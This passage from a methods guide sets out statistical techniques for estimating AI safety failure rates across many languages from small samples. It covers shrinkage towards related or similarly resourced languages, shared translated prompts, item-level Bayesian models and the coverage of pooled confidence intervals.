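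The pattern across languages does not follow language family. Odia, Punjabi and Kannada had high rates of refusals and ambiguous responses, while Hindi and Marathi had more safe responses. Kannada is Dravidian, and the other four are Indo-Aryan.

Failure rates from another test of Indian languages show the same thing more directly. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the average share of harmful responses from three open models given 280 prompts per language.

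| Language | Group | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 6.1% |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | 10.2% |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 10.4% |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 22.0% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 21.1% |

A tester with few Gujarati items might shrink the Gujarati estimate towards the rate for its three related languages, but that rate is 8.9%, less than half the one measured for Gujarati. Kannada would have been a far better guide, although it is unrelated. Resource level does not rank these languages well either, since Assamese has less web text than Gujarati but a lower failure rate. That lower rate may partly reflect poor comprehension, because about 60% of Assamese responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

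Aziz and colleagues saw "no stable language-family or script pattern" across their three models, but they were measuring how well a classifier transfers between languages, not failure rates. The classifier detects harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. They calibrated it with examples from one low-resource language and tested it on another. For Gemma, calibrating on a different language worked almost as well as calibrating on the same one. For Llama, it worked much worse. Related languages did not stand out for either model.

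Their six languages could hardly have shown a family pattern, because only Swahili and Yoruba belong to the same family, so just one of the 15 possible pairs is related. Even if that pair had been the most alike, there would be a 1 in 15 (about 7%) probability of this happening by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Swahili and Yoruba are also the only two that use the Latin alphabet, so the test could not have separated the effect of family from that of script. The researchers say six languages are too few to draw a conclusion about language types.

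Their refusal rates are more useful here because they cover all 23 languages. Five of the six low-resource languages have relatives in the set: Hindi for Sinhala, Arabic and Hebrew for Amharic, Chinese for Burmese, and Swahili and Yoruba for each other. Predicting a language's refusal rate from its relatives gives an average error of 32 percentage points over the three models, compared with 12 points when predicting from the other five low-resource languages.

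Most of that difference arises because Hindi, Arabic, Hebrew and Chinese have far more text than the languages they are used to predict, so the comparison mainly shows that resource level matters more than language family. Swahili and Yoruba are a fairer test because both have little text. Their refusal rates differ by 18 to 21 points in each model, whereas the average pair of low-resource languages differs by 12 to 17. One pair of distantly related languages cannot settle the question, but this result does not support borrowing by family.

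### Borrowing from other tests and systems

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns from the data how much each kind of similarity matters, so a tester doesn't have to decide this in advance. The method was designed for groups of people defined by attributes such as sex and age. Its prior for each group's error rate is the sum of a shift shared by all groups, an effect for the group's sex, an effect for its age, and an effect specific to that group. For languages, resource level and family could replace sex and age.

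Each effect has its own variance, and the covariance between two languages is the sum of the variances of the effects they share. Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 4 for the shared shift, 16 for resource level, 1 for family and 9 for the language's own effect, for a total of 30. Two unrelated languages at the same resource level then have a covariance of 20 (4 + 16) and a correlation of 0.67. Two related languages at different resource levels have a covariance of 5 (4 + 1) and a correlation of 0.17. Data from one language would therefore affect the other's estimate much more in the first pair than in the second.

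SureMap chooses the variances by minimizing Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error of shrunken estimates without knowing the true rates. In the simplest case, with J languages, a fixed target and the same s² for each, it is

estimated error = (1 − w)² × S + 2w × J × s² − J × s²

where S is the sum of squared distances between the direct estimates and the target. The first term grows as the estimates move away from the data, and the second grows as they follow the data's noise. The minimum is at w = 1 − J × s²/S, which is close to the James-Stein weight. With several variances, software searches for the best combination, and it can set the family variance to zero if family does not help. In tests on US census data, most of the benefit came from the shared shift and the effects of single attributes, while adding combinations of two attributes brought no further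 gain.

The method can also borrow across tests. It estimates the typical pattern over groups from all the tests together, then shrinks each test's results towards that pattern while allowing the test's overall level to differ. Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian data to predict people's income bracket and measured its errors in the other states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, borrowing across states improved the estimates in 48 of the 50 cases and typically halved their error. Borrowing helped even when only one other test was available.

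A safety tester could borrow results from older prompt sets, earlier versions of the system or competing systems. The published experiments changed the data but kept the model fixed, so they do not show that one AI system's failures predict another's. Accuracy results are encouraging, though, because on most benchmarks the languages ranked in broadly similar order across the seven models Uppadhyay and colleagues tested.

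Another system's refusal rates may add little beyond the general gap between high- and low-resource languages. Across the 23 languages in the test by Aziz and colleagues, the refusal rates of any two models correlate at 0.81 to 0.90. Among the six low-resource languages, the correlations are 0.49, −0.02 and −0.34. Six languages are too few to measure a correlation well, but the disagreements are large. Of these six, Gemma refused most often in Swahili, where Qwen had its second-lowest refusal rate, after Amharic.

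An earlier version of the same system should be a better guide, because the two versions usually share much of their training data. Its results can still be misleading when an upgrade changes how well the system understands a language, as happened with Grok in Amharic.

Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases estimates towards less disparity, which can make a system look fairer than it is. The same warning applies to every method in this section, and a regression on plausible covariates can make the bias harder to notice.

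### What to use instead of kinship

On present evidence, language family is a poor guide to which languages share safety failures. Very close relatives such as Hindi and Urdu may be an exception, but the studies above do not test this. A tester with 40 or more languages can include a family effect whose variance the data can reduce to zero. Ten languages provide too little information to estimate that variance, so it is better to leave family out.

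Resource level is the best starting point, because it is free, available for almost every language and supported by data on both accuracy and refusals. Using it also makes it safer to assume that a language's failure rate is unrelated to its number of test items, because the prediction already accounts for a lack of text in that language.

The most useful addition is probably a measure of how well the system under test understands each language, such as the share of harmless prompts it answers sensibly. This varies between systems and needs no safety judge, although speakers still have to check the answers. Failures can be rare both where a system barely understands a language and where it understands it well, so the regression should allow a curve or treat languages the system understands very poorly as a separate group. With 40 languages, the data can support only about two or three covariates,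 and the tester should choose them before seeing the results.

None of these predictors justifies ignoring local data. If failure rates in low-resource languages vary around their predictions as much as the refusal rates did, t is about 12 percentage points rather than the 3 points in the worked example. Ten local items would then receive 41% of the weight for a language with a predicted failure rate of 30%, and 50 items would receive 77%.

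## Modelling every response when languages share the same prompts

These weights assume that each language's items are a separate sample of prompts. Most testers instead translate one list into every language, so an unusually provocative prompt raises the failure count in all of them at once. Fifty translations of one prompt therefore provide much less information about a system's overall failure rate than fifty different prompts would, but shared prompts make languages easier to compare. A statistical model of individual responses can account for both effects.

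### How much information translated copies add

Let r be the correlation between the results of the same prompt in two languages. It is 0 if a failure in Hindi makes a failure in Swahili no more likely, and 1 if every prompt fails either in all languages or in none. With n prompts in L languages and a failure rate of p in each, the sampling variance of the overall rate is

[p(1 − p)/(n × L)] × [1 + (L − 1)r]

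The first bracket is the variance for independent items. The second is the design effect, the factor by which the shared prompts increase that variance. With ten prompts in 50 languages and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 500 responses therefore give about as much information about the overall rate as 32 independent ones. If that rate is 10%, its standard error is 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 under the formula for independent items.

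Adding more languages barely helps. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, ten prompts in 100 languages give about as much information as 33 independent responses, and no number of languages can raise that figure above 10/0.3, or 33.3. Twenty prompts in 25 languages produce half as many responses, but they give as much information as about 61 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for estimating this loss directly from test results. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of responses to the same question. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and means the 2,500 answers give only as much precision as about 700 independent ones.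 Safety prompts may behave differently, since a trick that works in English can become less effective when translated. Testers should therefore estimate r from their own results, although ten prompts are too few for a reliable estimate.

For a difference between two languages with equal failure rates, the same correlation is an advantage. The variance of the difference is

2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n

because a hard prompt raises both rates and cancels out in the subtraction. With 75 prompts, a rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for separate samples. Detecting the difference between Swahili and Tagalog discussed earlier would take about 540 shared prompts instead of 770 separate ones per language.

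*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparisons on the same items for this reason. Its software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so a language with ten prompts would get no result.

Shared prompts also change the estimate of the between-language variance, because the tester should subtract only (1 − r)s² from the variance of the direct estimates. For Gaikwad's five languages, the estimate would still be zero unless r exceeded 0.76.

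### The terms of the model

The item-level model works with single responses instead of one failure count per language. If p is the probability that a particular system responds unsafely to a particular prompt in a particular language, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + language + prompt + harm category + system + system-by-language

Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 5% to 12.5% and a rate of 50% to 73%. Every effect except the overall level has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance, which the software estimates from the data. The language effect can include a regression on resource level, as in the Fay-Herriot model.

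| Term | What it absorbs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Weaknesses that all systems share in a language | Languages differ only through the system-by-language term, so systems cannot inform one another |
| Prompt | The tendency of some prompts to draw unsafe responses in every language | The overall level looks too certain, and differences between languages look too uncertain |
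| Harm category | The tendency of whole types of request to fail more often | The model shrinks a new jailbreaking prompt towards the average of all prompts, which may be far too low |
| System | How safe a system is in general | Languages tested mainly on weak systems look unsafe |
| System-by-language | One system's particular weakness in one language | Results from other systems hide that weakness |

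The prompt and category terms also help when languages have different sets of prompts. In the joint testing exercise, the Cantonese and Farsi teams left out the jailbreaking prompts, which made their overall rates look better. An item-level model can estimate how hard those prompts are from the results in other languages and adjust the comparison, provided the prompts are about equally hard in every language.

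Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured how much precision is lost by omitting the prompt term, using six small language models and 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With an effect for subject but none for question, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question effect cut it to 1.30, a gain that would otherwise have required about 46% more questions. The same algebra applies when languages share prompts as when models share questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), whose tests include a safety benchmark, also gives each prompt its own effect because systems received the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions.

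Translation also creates dependence between responses. When "forge" became "copy" in the Malay prompt about handwriting, every system that received the prompt faced an easier request. If five systems comply, the model above would count their responses as five separate pieces of evidence about Malay, even though they all depend on one translation. Adding a prompt-by-language term corrects this. Estimating the term requires results from several systems or several responses per prompt, because with only one response for each prompt and language, the effect of a bad translation is indistinguishable from chance.

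### When one system fails in one language

Omitting the system-by-language term is most harmful in a safety test. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts to five systems in 40 languages. Every system fails on 5% of them in every language, except that the fifth system fails on 40% in Yoruba. Without the term, the model can fit the Yoruba failures only by raising its estimated failure rates for all five systems in Yoruba and, slightly, for the fifth system in every language. It estimates a Yoruba failure rate of about 13% for the fifth system and about 12% for each of the others.

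The model therefore underestimates the failure rate of one dangerous combination by a factor of three and more than doubles the rates of four safe ones. More data would not correct these estimates. With 10,000 prompts per language, the model would still estimate about 13% for the fifth system, but with a very narrow interval.

Including the term lets the fifth system's Yoruba rate differ from the general pattern as far as the evidence supports. How far depends on the term's variance, which was substantial in the accuracy and refusal tests discussed earlier. If systems differ from one another more in low-resource languages than in others, the term needs a separate variance for those languages, as the language effect does.

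A tester with only one system can leave the term out, because the language effects then describe that system alone. With two or three systems, the data contain little information about the term's variance, so its estimate depends largely on the prior.

### Setting the priors

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is the most practical guide to fitting such models to AI tests. The framework comes from the UK AI Security Institute and includes a free software package. The paper recommends mildly informative priors and a prior predictive check, in which the tester simulates results from the priors alone to see whether they look plausible.

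The priors in their examples would fail that check in most safety tests. The overall level has a normal prior centred on log-odds of zero with a standard deviation of 1, which implies a typical rate of 50% and a 95% range of roughly 12% to 88%. That suits a test of accuracy, but a failure rate of 1% (log-odds of −4.6) is far below that range. A prior centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1.5 covers rates from about 0.3% to 49%, which is more reasonable for harmful prompts.

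The priors on variation between groups matter even more. Several of the examples use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. At a failure rate of 10%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is less than one percentage point. This narrow prior did no harm in the first example, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, enough data to outweigh it. With ten items per language, the prior would largely determine the estimates. If the mean rate is 10%, the estimate for a language with four failures in ten items is 10.3% when the standard deviation between languages is 0.1, and about 28% when it is 1.

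The African-language results of Akinode and colleagues suggest that the larger value is more realistic. Their standard deviations between languages, 8 and 20 percentage points, are roughly 0.4 and 1 in log-odds. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 is therefore a better starting point for both the language and the system-by-language terms, and the tester should report how the estimates change with a scale of 0.5.

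Leaving out priors causes the opposite problem. Mandujano Reyes simulated results with real clusters and found that a standard non-Bayesian package could still estimate the cluster variance as zero, as happened with Gaikwad's five languages.

### Repeated responses to one prompt

AI systems usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Miller splits the sampling variance into two parts:

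[variance between prompts + (average variance within a prompt)/K]/n

where K is the number of responses per prompt. Repetition reduces only the second part. If prompts' failure rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two responses per prompt would cut the total variance by a third, four would cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two-thirds. Most harmful prompts draw much more consistent behaviour than that, so the gain is usually smaller.

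Repeated responses to a prompt should enter the model as one count, such as two unsafe responses out of five. Entering them as separate prompts makes the intervals too narrow. The counts often cluster at the extremes, because many prompts always fail or never do. Luettgau and colleagues saw this pattern in GAIA, a test of 165 tasks for AI agents, where a beta-binomial model predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial one. A tester with several responses per prompt can use the same kind of model or add the prompt-by-language term.

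Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how much a system varies its word choice), because this changes the behaviour under test. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in five at the normal setting could look safe at a temperature of zero.

### Checking the fit

The software explores plausible values of all the effects by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes thousands of random steps through the possible combinations. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains, discard the first 2,000 steps of each and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000. They then check that

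- the chains agree with one another, which a statistic called R-hat measures (it should be very close to 1.00);
- the software reports few or no "divergences", which are steps where its calculations broke down;
- the number of effectively independent draws is large, ideally at least the number of steps kept per chain.

Divergences are common when a variance may be close to zero, as it often is with few languages. Writing each language effect as the standard deviation times a standard normal variable usually helps. This doesn't change the model but makes it easier to sample from.

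A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because they test only the calculation. To test the model itself, the tester can use it to simulate new failure counts and compare them with the observed ones. This is a posterior predictive check, which Luettgau and colleagues mention but do not explain. The steps are simple:

1. Take one set of plausible values from the fitted model.
2. Simulate a safe or unsafe response for every item in the test.
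3. Record the features that matter, such as the highest failure count for any system and language, the number of languages with no failures, and the number of prompts that fail in most languages.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and see where the observed figures fall in the simulated range.

In the Yoruba example, the model without the system-by-language term would predict about 13 failures in 100 for the fifth system. The simulations would almost never reach the observed 40, so the tester would see that something was missing. With only ten prompts per language, however, the observed count would be four, and about 4% of simulations would produce at least that many. Among 200 combinations of system and language, a result like that would not stand out. The tester should therefore include the term from the start rather than wait for a check to show that it is needed.

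### From log-odds back to a failure rate

The fitted effects are in log-odds, but readers need a failure rate for a stated population of prompts. Converting a language's log-odds directly gives the rate for a prompt of average difficulty, which can be much lower than the average rate across prompts. Suppose the log-odds for that prompt are −3, a rate of 4.7%, and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average rate is then 9.7%, because hard prompts raise the average more than easy ones lower it. The tester therefore has to calculate the rate for many simulated prompts and average the results.

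The next step is poststratification, which weights each harm category by its share of the population:

failure rate = sum over categories of (category's share × average rate in that category)

Repeating the calculation for each draw from the fitted model gives a range of rates, and so an interval. Pollsters use the same method to turn a national survey into estimates for each constituency.

The weights can change the overall rate considerably. Gaikwad's rate of 9.3% in the five languages other than English would fall to 7.4% if real harmful requests were 80% standard and 20% contextual, and rise to 16.2% if those proportions were reversed.

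Pollsters can take their weights from a census, but no comparable count of harmful requests exists. A developer can estimate the share of each type of request from its own usage records, while outside testers usually have to assume a mix and state it. Applying the same mix to every language isolates differences in the system's behaviour. Rates based on each language's own mix come closer to the harm that users of that language encounter, but they can differ between languages only because people ask for different things.

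The tester must also decide whether the rate describes only the prompts in the test or all similar prompts. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the larger population of questions the set represents. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from sampling the questions.

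The item-level model is a type of mixed model. NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions.

### What the published tests support

The HiBayES examples show how to fit the models, but they are weak evidence that hierarchical models are more accurate, because nobody knew the true values. Luettgau and colleagues point out that the models' 95% intervals are much wider than the usual standard errors, but one standard error either side of an estimate gives only about a 68% interval. For Claude's 47% on coding, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 44% to 50%, nearly the same as the model's 44% to 49%, as expected with over 1,000 items.

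One of their rules would be dangerous in a safety test. They treat two rates as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A language with two failures in ten items has a Jeffreys interval from 4.4% to 50.3%, which contains the interval for a language with 100 failures in 1,000. By this rule the two are equally safe, although the first could have a failure rate of 40%. The fewer items a language has, the more easily it would pass. A tester who wants to show equivalence should instead choose the largest acceptable difference beforehand and check that the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

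*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a paper by Llewellyn, Gray and two colleagues for a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, tested a model's predictions against results left out of the fit. The model represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, groups similar prompts and gives each group one success rate. The tests covered four sets of attacks and two small language models, with 25 responses per prompt. The average prediction error fell by between 4% and 73%. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

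Because the statistical model weights every group equally, it also changes what the overall rate means. On one set of attacks, the success rate against one language model fell from 31% to about 26% because a large group of near-duplicates no longer dominated the average. Equal weighting is sensible if each group represents one kind of attack, but the tester should state it, since it is another choice of prompt population.

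The method is more useful for finding near-duplicates within the original list than for grouping translations, because a tester already knows which prompts are translations of each other. Llewellyn and colleagues found mild clustering in the standard and contextual prompts of HarmBench. Gaikwad's 75 prompts came from that collection, so they may provide only as much information as a somewhat smaller number of independent prompts.

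*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measures how much of the variation in multilingual scores comes from the language, the choice of test questions and the randomness of the model's answers. The study ran four language models on a question-answering test with the same questions in each language. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages. Within a language, the choice of questions typically contributed 0.6 to 1.2 points and randomness in the answers 0.4 to 0.8.

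Differences between languages account for most of the variation there because the test sets are large. With a hundredth as many questions, the variation due to questions would be ten times as large, about 6 to 12 points, which is as large as the real differences between languages. Sälevä and colleagues also resample each language separately, so their method has no term for the questions that languages share. It therefore tends to understate the uncertainty of an average over languages and overstate the uncertainty of a difference between two languages.

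None of these models removes errors in the labels. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed estimating an AI judge's reliability in the same model as the test results, which would carry uncertainty about the judge into the estimated failure rates. To compare languages, such a model would also need to let the judge's accuracy vary by language.

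## Computing intervals for pooled estimates

Pooled estimates need intervals as much as direct estimates do, and the usual formula gives pooled estimates much shorter intervals than direct ones. However, a 95% interval around a pooled estimate contains the true failure rate 95% of the time only on average over all languages. For a language far from the mean, the interval can miss the true rate most of the time.

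### Average coverage and coverage for each language

Over all languages, the pooled estimate has an average squared error of w × s², so the usual 95% interval is

pooled estimate ± 1.96 × √w × s

Suppose the true failure rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation (t) of 5 percentage points, and each language has 15 items. The direct estimates then have a standard error (s) of about 7.7 points, and w is about 0.3. The pooled interval extends 8.2 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 15.2 points for an interval around the direct estimate.

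Pooling makes the interval shorter, but it also moves it towards the mean. If a language's true rate is k standard deviations above the mean, the pooled estimate is too low by (1 − w) × k × t on average. Comparing this bias with the width of the interval gives the coverage for that language:

coverage = Φ(a − b) − Φ(−a − b), where a = 1.96/√w and b = k × √((1 − w)/w)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Burris and Hoff (2018) derive an equivalent formula in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*. The table applies the formula to this example.

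| True failure rate | Standard deviations above the mean | Coverage, 15 items (w = 0.3) | Coverage, 75 items (w = 0.68) | Coverage, 670 items (w = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | over 99.9% | 98% | 96% |
| 15% | 1 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 2 | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 25% | 3 | 16% | 62% | 90% |

If the true rates follow a normal distribution, coverage in each column averages 95% over all languages. With 15 items, nearly half of the misses come from the 5% of languages whose true rates are more than two standard deviations from the mean. In practice these are the unsafe languages, those with high failure rates, because a rate more than two standard deviations below the mean of 10% would have to be negative. For the language with a true rate of 25%, a typical interval runs from 6% to 23%, which is too low to include the true rate.

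The formula assumes normal errors. With actual failure counts from 15 items, coverage is about 60% at a true rate of 20% and 31% at 25%, which is partly better than the table's figures but still far below 95%.

Coverage varies less when no group is far from the rest. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, studied household radon levels in Minnesota counties. They treated each county's measured average as its true value and simulated 10,000 new surveys. Coverage of the pooled intervals averaged about 95% and ranged from 91% to 98% across counties. Burris and Hoff warn that such intervals do worst in counties with exceptional radon levels, including those with very high levels, which most need action.

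### Why the usual interval is too short even on average

The usual formula treats the mean and the between-language variance as known, although the tester estimates both from the same results. Yoshimori and Lahiri (2014), in *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval*, calculate how much coverage this costs. If m languages have equal numbers of items and a common mean, and r is s²/t², their result for a standard estimate of t² becomes

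average coverage ≈ 95% − 11.5 points × (5r + 2.4r²)/m

When w is 0.5, average coverage is about 93% with 40 languages and 89% with 15. When w is 0.3, it is about 88% even with 40 languages. The approximation is rough for small m, but it shows that the intervals are least reliable when pooling changes the estimates most.

In the extreme case of Gaikwad's five non-English languages, the estimated t² is zero, so the formula gives each an interval from 9.3% to 9.3%. Allowing for uncertainty in the mean widens the interval to 6.4–12.3%, but still assumes that all five have the same failure rate.

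### Corrections for the estimated mean and variance

N. G. N. Prasad and J. N. K. Rao published a correction in 1990, which Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, explain term by term. With equal numbers of items and a common mean, it replaces the squared error w × s² with

w × s² + (1 − w) × s²/m + 4(1 − w) × s²/m

The second term accounts for the error from estimating the mean. Half of the third term accounts for the error from estimating t², and the other half corrects a downward bias in the first term. In the example with 15 items per language, the intervals for a test of 40 languages would extend 9.4 points either side of the estimate instead of 8.2.

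The Prasad-Rao correction assumes normal errors, known sampling variances and many groups. Yoshimori and Lahiri note that even under these assumptions, the coverage error of intervals using the correction shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of groups. They also cite a simulation in which these intervals performed poorly in small samples.

The correction works worst when the estimate of t² is close to zero. Datta and Ghosh estimated median family income in 15 southeastern US states. In the version with equal sampling variances, the correction used an estimate of t² less than a tenth of the one from a full Bayesian analysis. With the states' actual sampling variances, the correction gave North Carolina and Florida larger errors than their direct estimates had. For Tagalog in Gaikwad's test, the correction gives an interval from about 3% to 16%, no shorter than one based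 on the Tagalog results alone.

A full Bayesian fit averages over plausible values of the mean and t², so its variance includes how much a language's pooled estimate changes as t² changes. With a half-normal prior on t (scale 5 points), the Tagalog interval runs from about 4% to 13%, slightly narrower than the Wilson interval of 2.9% to 14.7%. Datta and Ghosh report that the US Census Bureau uses this measure of uncertainty for its small-area income and poverty estimates. The item-level models described earlier produce this measure automatically and can also account for shared prompts.

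A Bayesian fit still depends on its priors and on the assumed shape of the distribution of true rates. It also does not give each language 95% coverage.

*Parametric bootstrap approximation to the distribution of EBLUP and related prediction intervals* (Chatterjee, Lahiri and Li, 2008) develops another option, the parametric bootstrap, for models of this kind. The tester simulates true rates and test results from the fitted model, calculates pooled estimates from the simulated results, and measures how far they fall from the simulated true rates. Those distances replace the multiplier 1.96. In theory, the coverage error shrinks faster as the number of groups grows, but the simulations are only as accurate as the fitted model. Yoshimori and Lahiri cite two studies in which the method did poorly with a common estimate of t².

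### When the true rates are not normally distributed

Most languages could easily have safety failure rates close to the mean, while a few have rates far above it. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that in that case the average coverage of the usual 95% interval can fall as low as 74%, even if the tester knows the mean and t² exactly.

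The worst case occurs when w is close to zero. The interval is then roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 × t, whatever the language's own results. In any distribution, at most 26% (1/1.96²) of languages can lie at least 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, and if that many do, the interval misses nearly all of them. Armstrong and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if w is at least 0.3, the usual interval loses less than five percentage points of average coverage in this way.

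Their robust interval keeps the pooled estimate but uses a larger multiplier:

1. Estimate the mean or regression line, t², and the kurtosis of the true rates, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are.
2. Calculate each pooled estimate in the usual way.
3. Among all distributions with that variance and kurtosis, find the one that gives the lowest average coverage.
4. Choose a multiplier that raises coverage to 95% even for that distribution, and extend the interval by this multiplier × w × s on each side.

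In the 15-item example, a version of the interval that uses only the variance extends about 12 points on either side instead of 8. Including the kurtosis usually shortens the interval. When the true rates are normally distributed and w is at least 0.1, the robust interval is at most 11.4% longer than the usual one.

Armstrong and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of distribution and variance with 100, 200 or 500 groups. With normal errors, worst average coverage was between 79% and 85% for the usual interval and about 92% or higher for the robust interval. With skewed errors and only ten observations per group, the robust interval's worst average coverage fell to 88%. Failure counts from ten items are also skewed, and few safety tests cover 100 languages, so these simulations are limited evidence for a typical test.

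The standard version also assumes that the spread of true rates around their predictions doesn't depend on the covariates or the number of items. The refusal rates in low-resource languages violated that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues suggest checking it by estimating the variance and kurtosis separately for different kinds of groups, but a test of 40 languages provides little data for this.

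The method also needs estimates of the mean and t² that approach the truth as the number of groups grows, which shared prompts prevent.

Robust intervals still have 95% coverage only on average across languages. In the example, the version based on variance alone has coverage of about 75% for a language three standard deviations from the mean and about 20% for a language four standard deviations away.

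### Exact coverage for each language

Yu and Hoff construct intervals that have 95% coverage for every group and use data from other groups only to make the intervals shorter on average. Burris and Hoff extend the method to predictions from covariates and neighbouring areas.

The method builds a 95% interval from every candidate rate that a test with a 5% error rate does not reject. The standard test splits this 5% equally, rejecting a candidate if the measured rate is among the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5% of the results that candidate would produce. Any other split also gives 95% coverage, even if the split differs between candidates.

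Yu and Hoff use the rate predicted from the other groups to choose how to split the 5% error probability between unusually low and unusually high results. For candidate rates well above the prediction, they assign nearly all of the 5% to unusually low results, which places the upper limit 1.645 standard errors above the measured rate instead of 1.96. They do the reverse for candidate rates well below the prediction.

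If the measured rate is close to the prediction, both limits move inwards and the interval is up to 16% shorter than the standard one. If the measured rate is far above the prediction, the upper limit still moves inwards, but the lower limit moves down towards the prediction, which can make the interval longer. The table compares intervals for a language with five failures in 15 items and assumes that the mean of 10% and standard deviation of 5 points are known.

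| Method | 95% interval | What has 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pooled interval | 9% to 25% | The average over languages, if true rates are normal |
| Robust pooled interval, variance only | 5% to 29% | The average over languages, for any distribution with this variance |
| Exact group interval | 12% to 46% | Each language, if sampling errors are normal |
| Direct interval, same normal errors | 18% to 49% | Each language, if sampling errors are normal |
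| Wilson interval | 15% to 58% | Each language, approximately |

Both pooled intervals exclude the measured rate of 33%. The exact interval includes that rate, but its lower limit is six points below the direct interval's, so it is weaker evidence that the language is unsafe.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that if intervals must have 95% coverage for every group, no method can make them more than 15% shorter on average than the standard ones. In Burris and Hoff's simulations of 49 areas with known sampling variances, the average reduction in length ranged from 0.4% to 13.2%.

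Their intervals for radon in 196 Midwestern counties were 23% to 26% shorter. Many of those counties had only a few sampled homes, and the sampling variances were unknown, which makes standard intervals very long and leaves more room to shorten them. Intervals for failure rates shorten less because the rate itself largely determines the sampling variance.

Exact coverage also depends on normal errors, which is a poor assumption for counts near zero. When a language has no observed failures, estimating s from its own results gives an interval of zero width, as with the Wald interval. Borrowing s from other languages gives the interval some width but does not make its coverage exact. Burris and Hoff leave intervals for discrete data to future work.

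The prediction must also be independent of the language's own results, and shared prompts violate this condition too. When failures are rare, a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval is safer.

### A test on clinical-trial subgroups

Medical researchers face the same choice when they ask whether a drug works equally well in every group of patients. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared direct and pooled estimates in simulated trials of 1,000 patients. They divided the patients into 25 overlapping subgroups by ten characteristics and ran each scenario 1,000 times. They tested two kinds of Bayesian model, one analysing each characteristic separately and one analysing all ten together, with wider and narrower priors on the differences between subgroups.

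Across these trials and a second set with a different outcome measure, pooling reduced the typical error by 8% to 43%. In the first set, pooled 95% intervals had average coverage of 90% to 97%, depending on the model and scenario. The lowest coverage for a single subgroup was 68%, when effects differed strongly between subgroups and the model had a narrow prior. Direct intervals had coverage of at least 93% in every subgroup.

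In one scenario, the drug worked in the population as a whole but had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients. This closely resembles a system that is safe in most languages and unsafe in one. The table shows how the methods performed for that subgroup and for the subgroup that looked worst in each simulated trial.

| Method | Coverage, subgroup with no benefit | Identified it as the worst | Coverage, worst-looking subgroup |
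|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 95% | 51% | 81% |
| Separate models, widest prior | 93% | 63% | 91% |
| Separate models, narrowest prior | 82% | 67% | 93% |
| Joint model, narrowest prior | 73% | 65% | 89% |

Pooling made the drug look beneficial in the subgroup where it had no effect, and narrower priors increased this bias. The pooled estimates still identified that subgroup more often, because small subgroups with unlucky results were less likely to look worst.

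The last column also shows that direct intervals, which have 95% coverage for a subgroup the researcher names beforehand, have only 81% coverage for one picked because it looked worst. A tester who tests 40 languages and then reports on the one that looks worst has the same problem. In this study, Wolbers and colleagues did not simulate yes-or-no outcomes such as failures, but they cite results from an unpublished thesis that suggest similar behaviour.

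### The dispute over poverty maps

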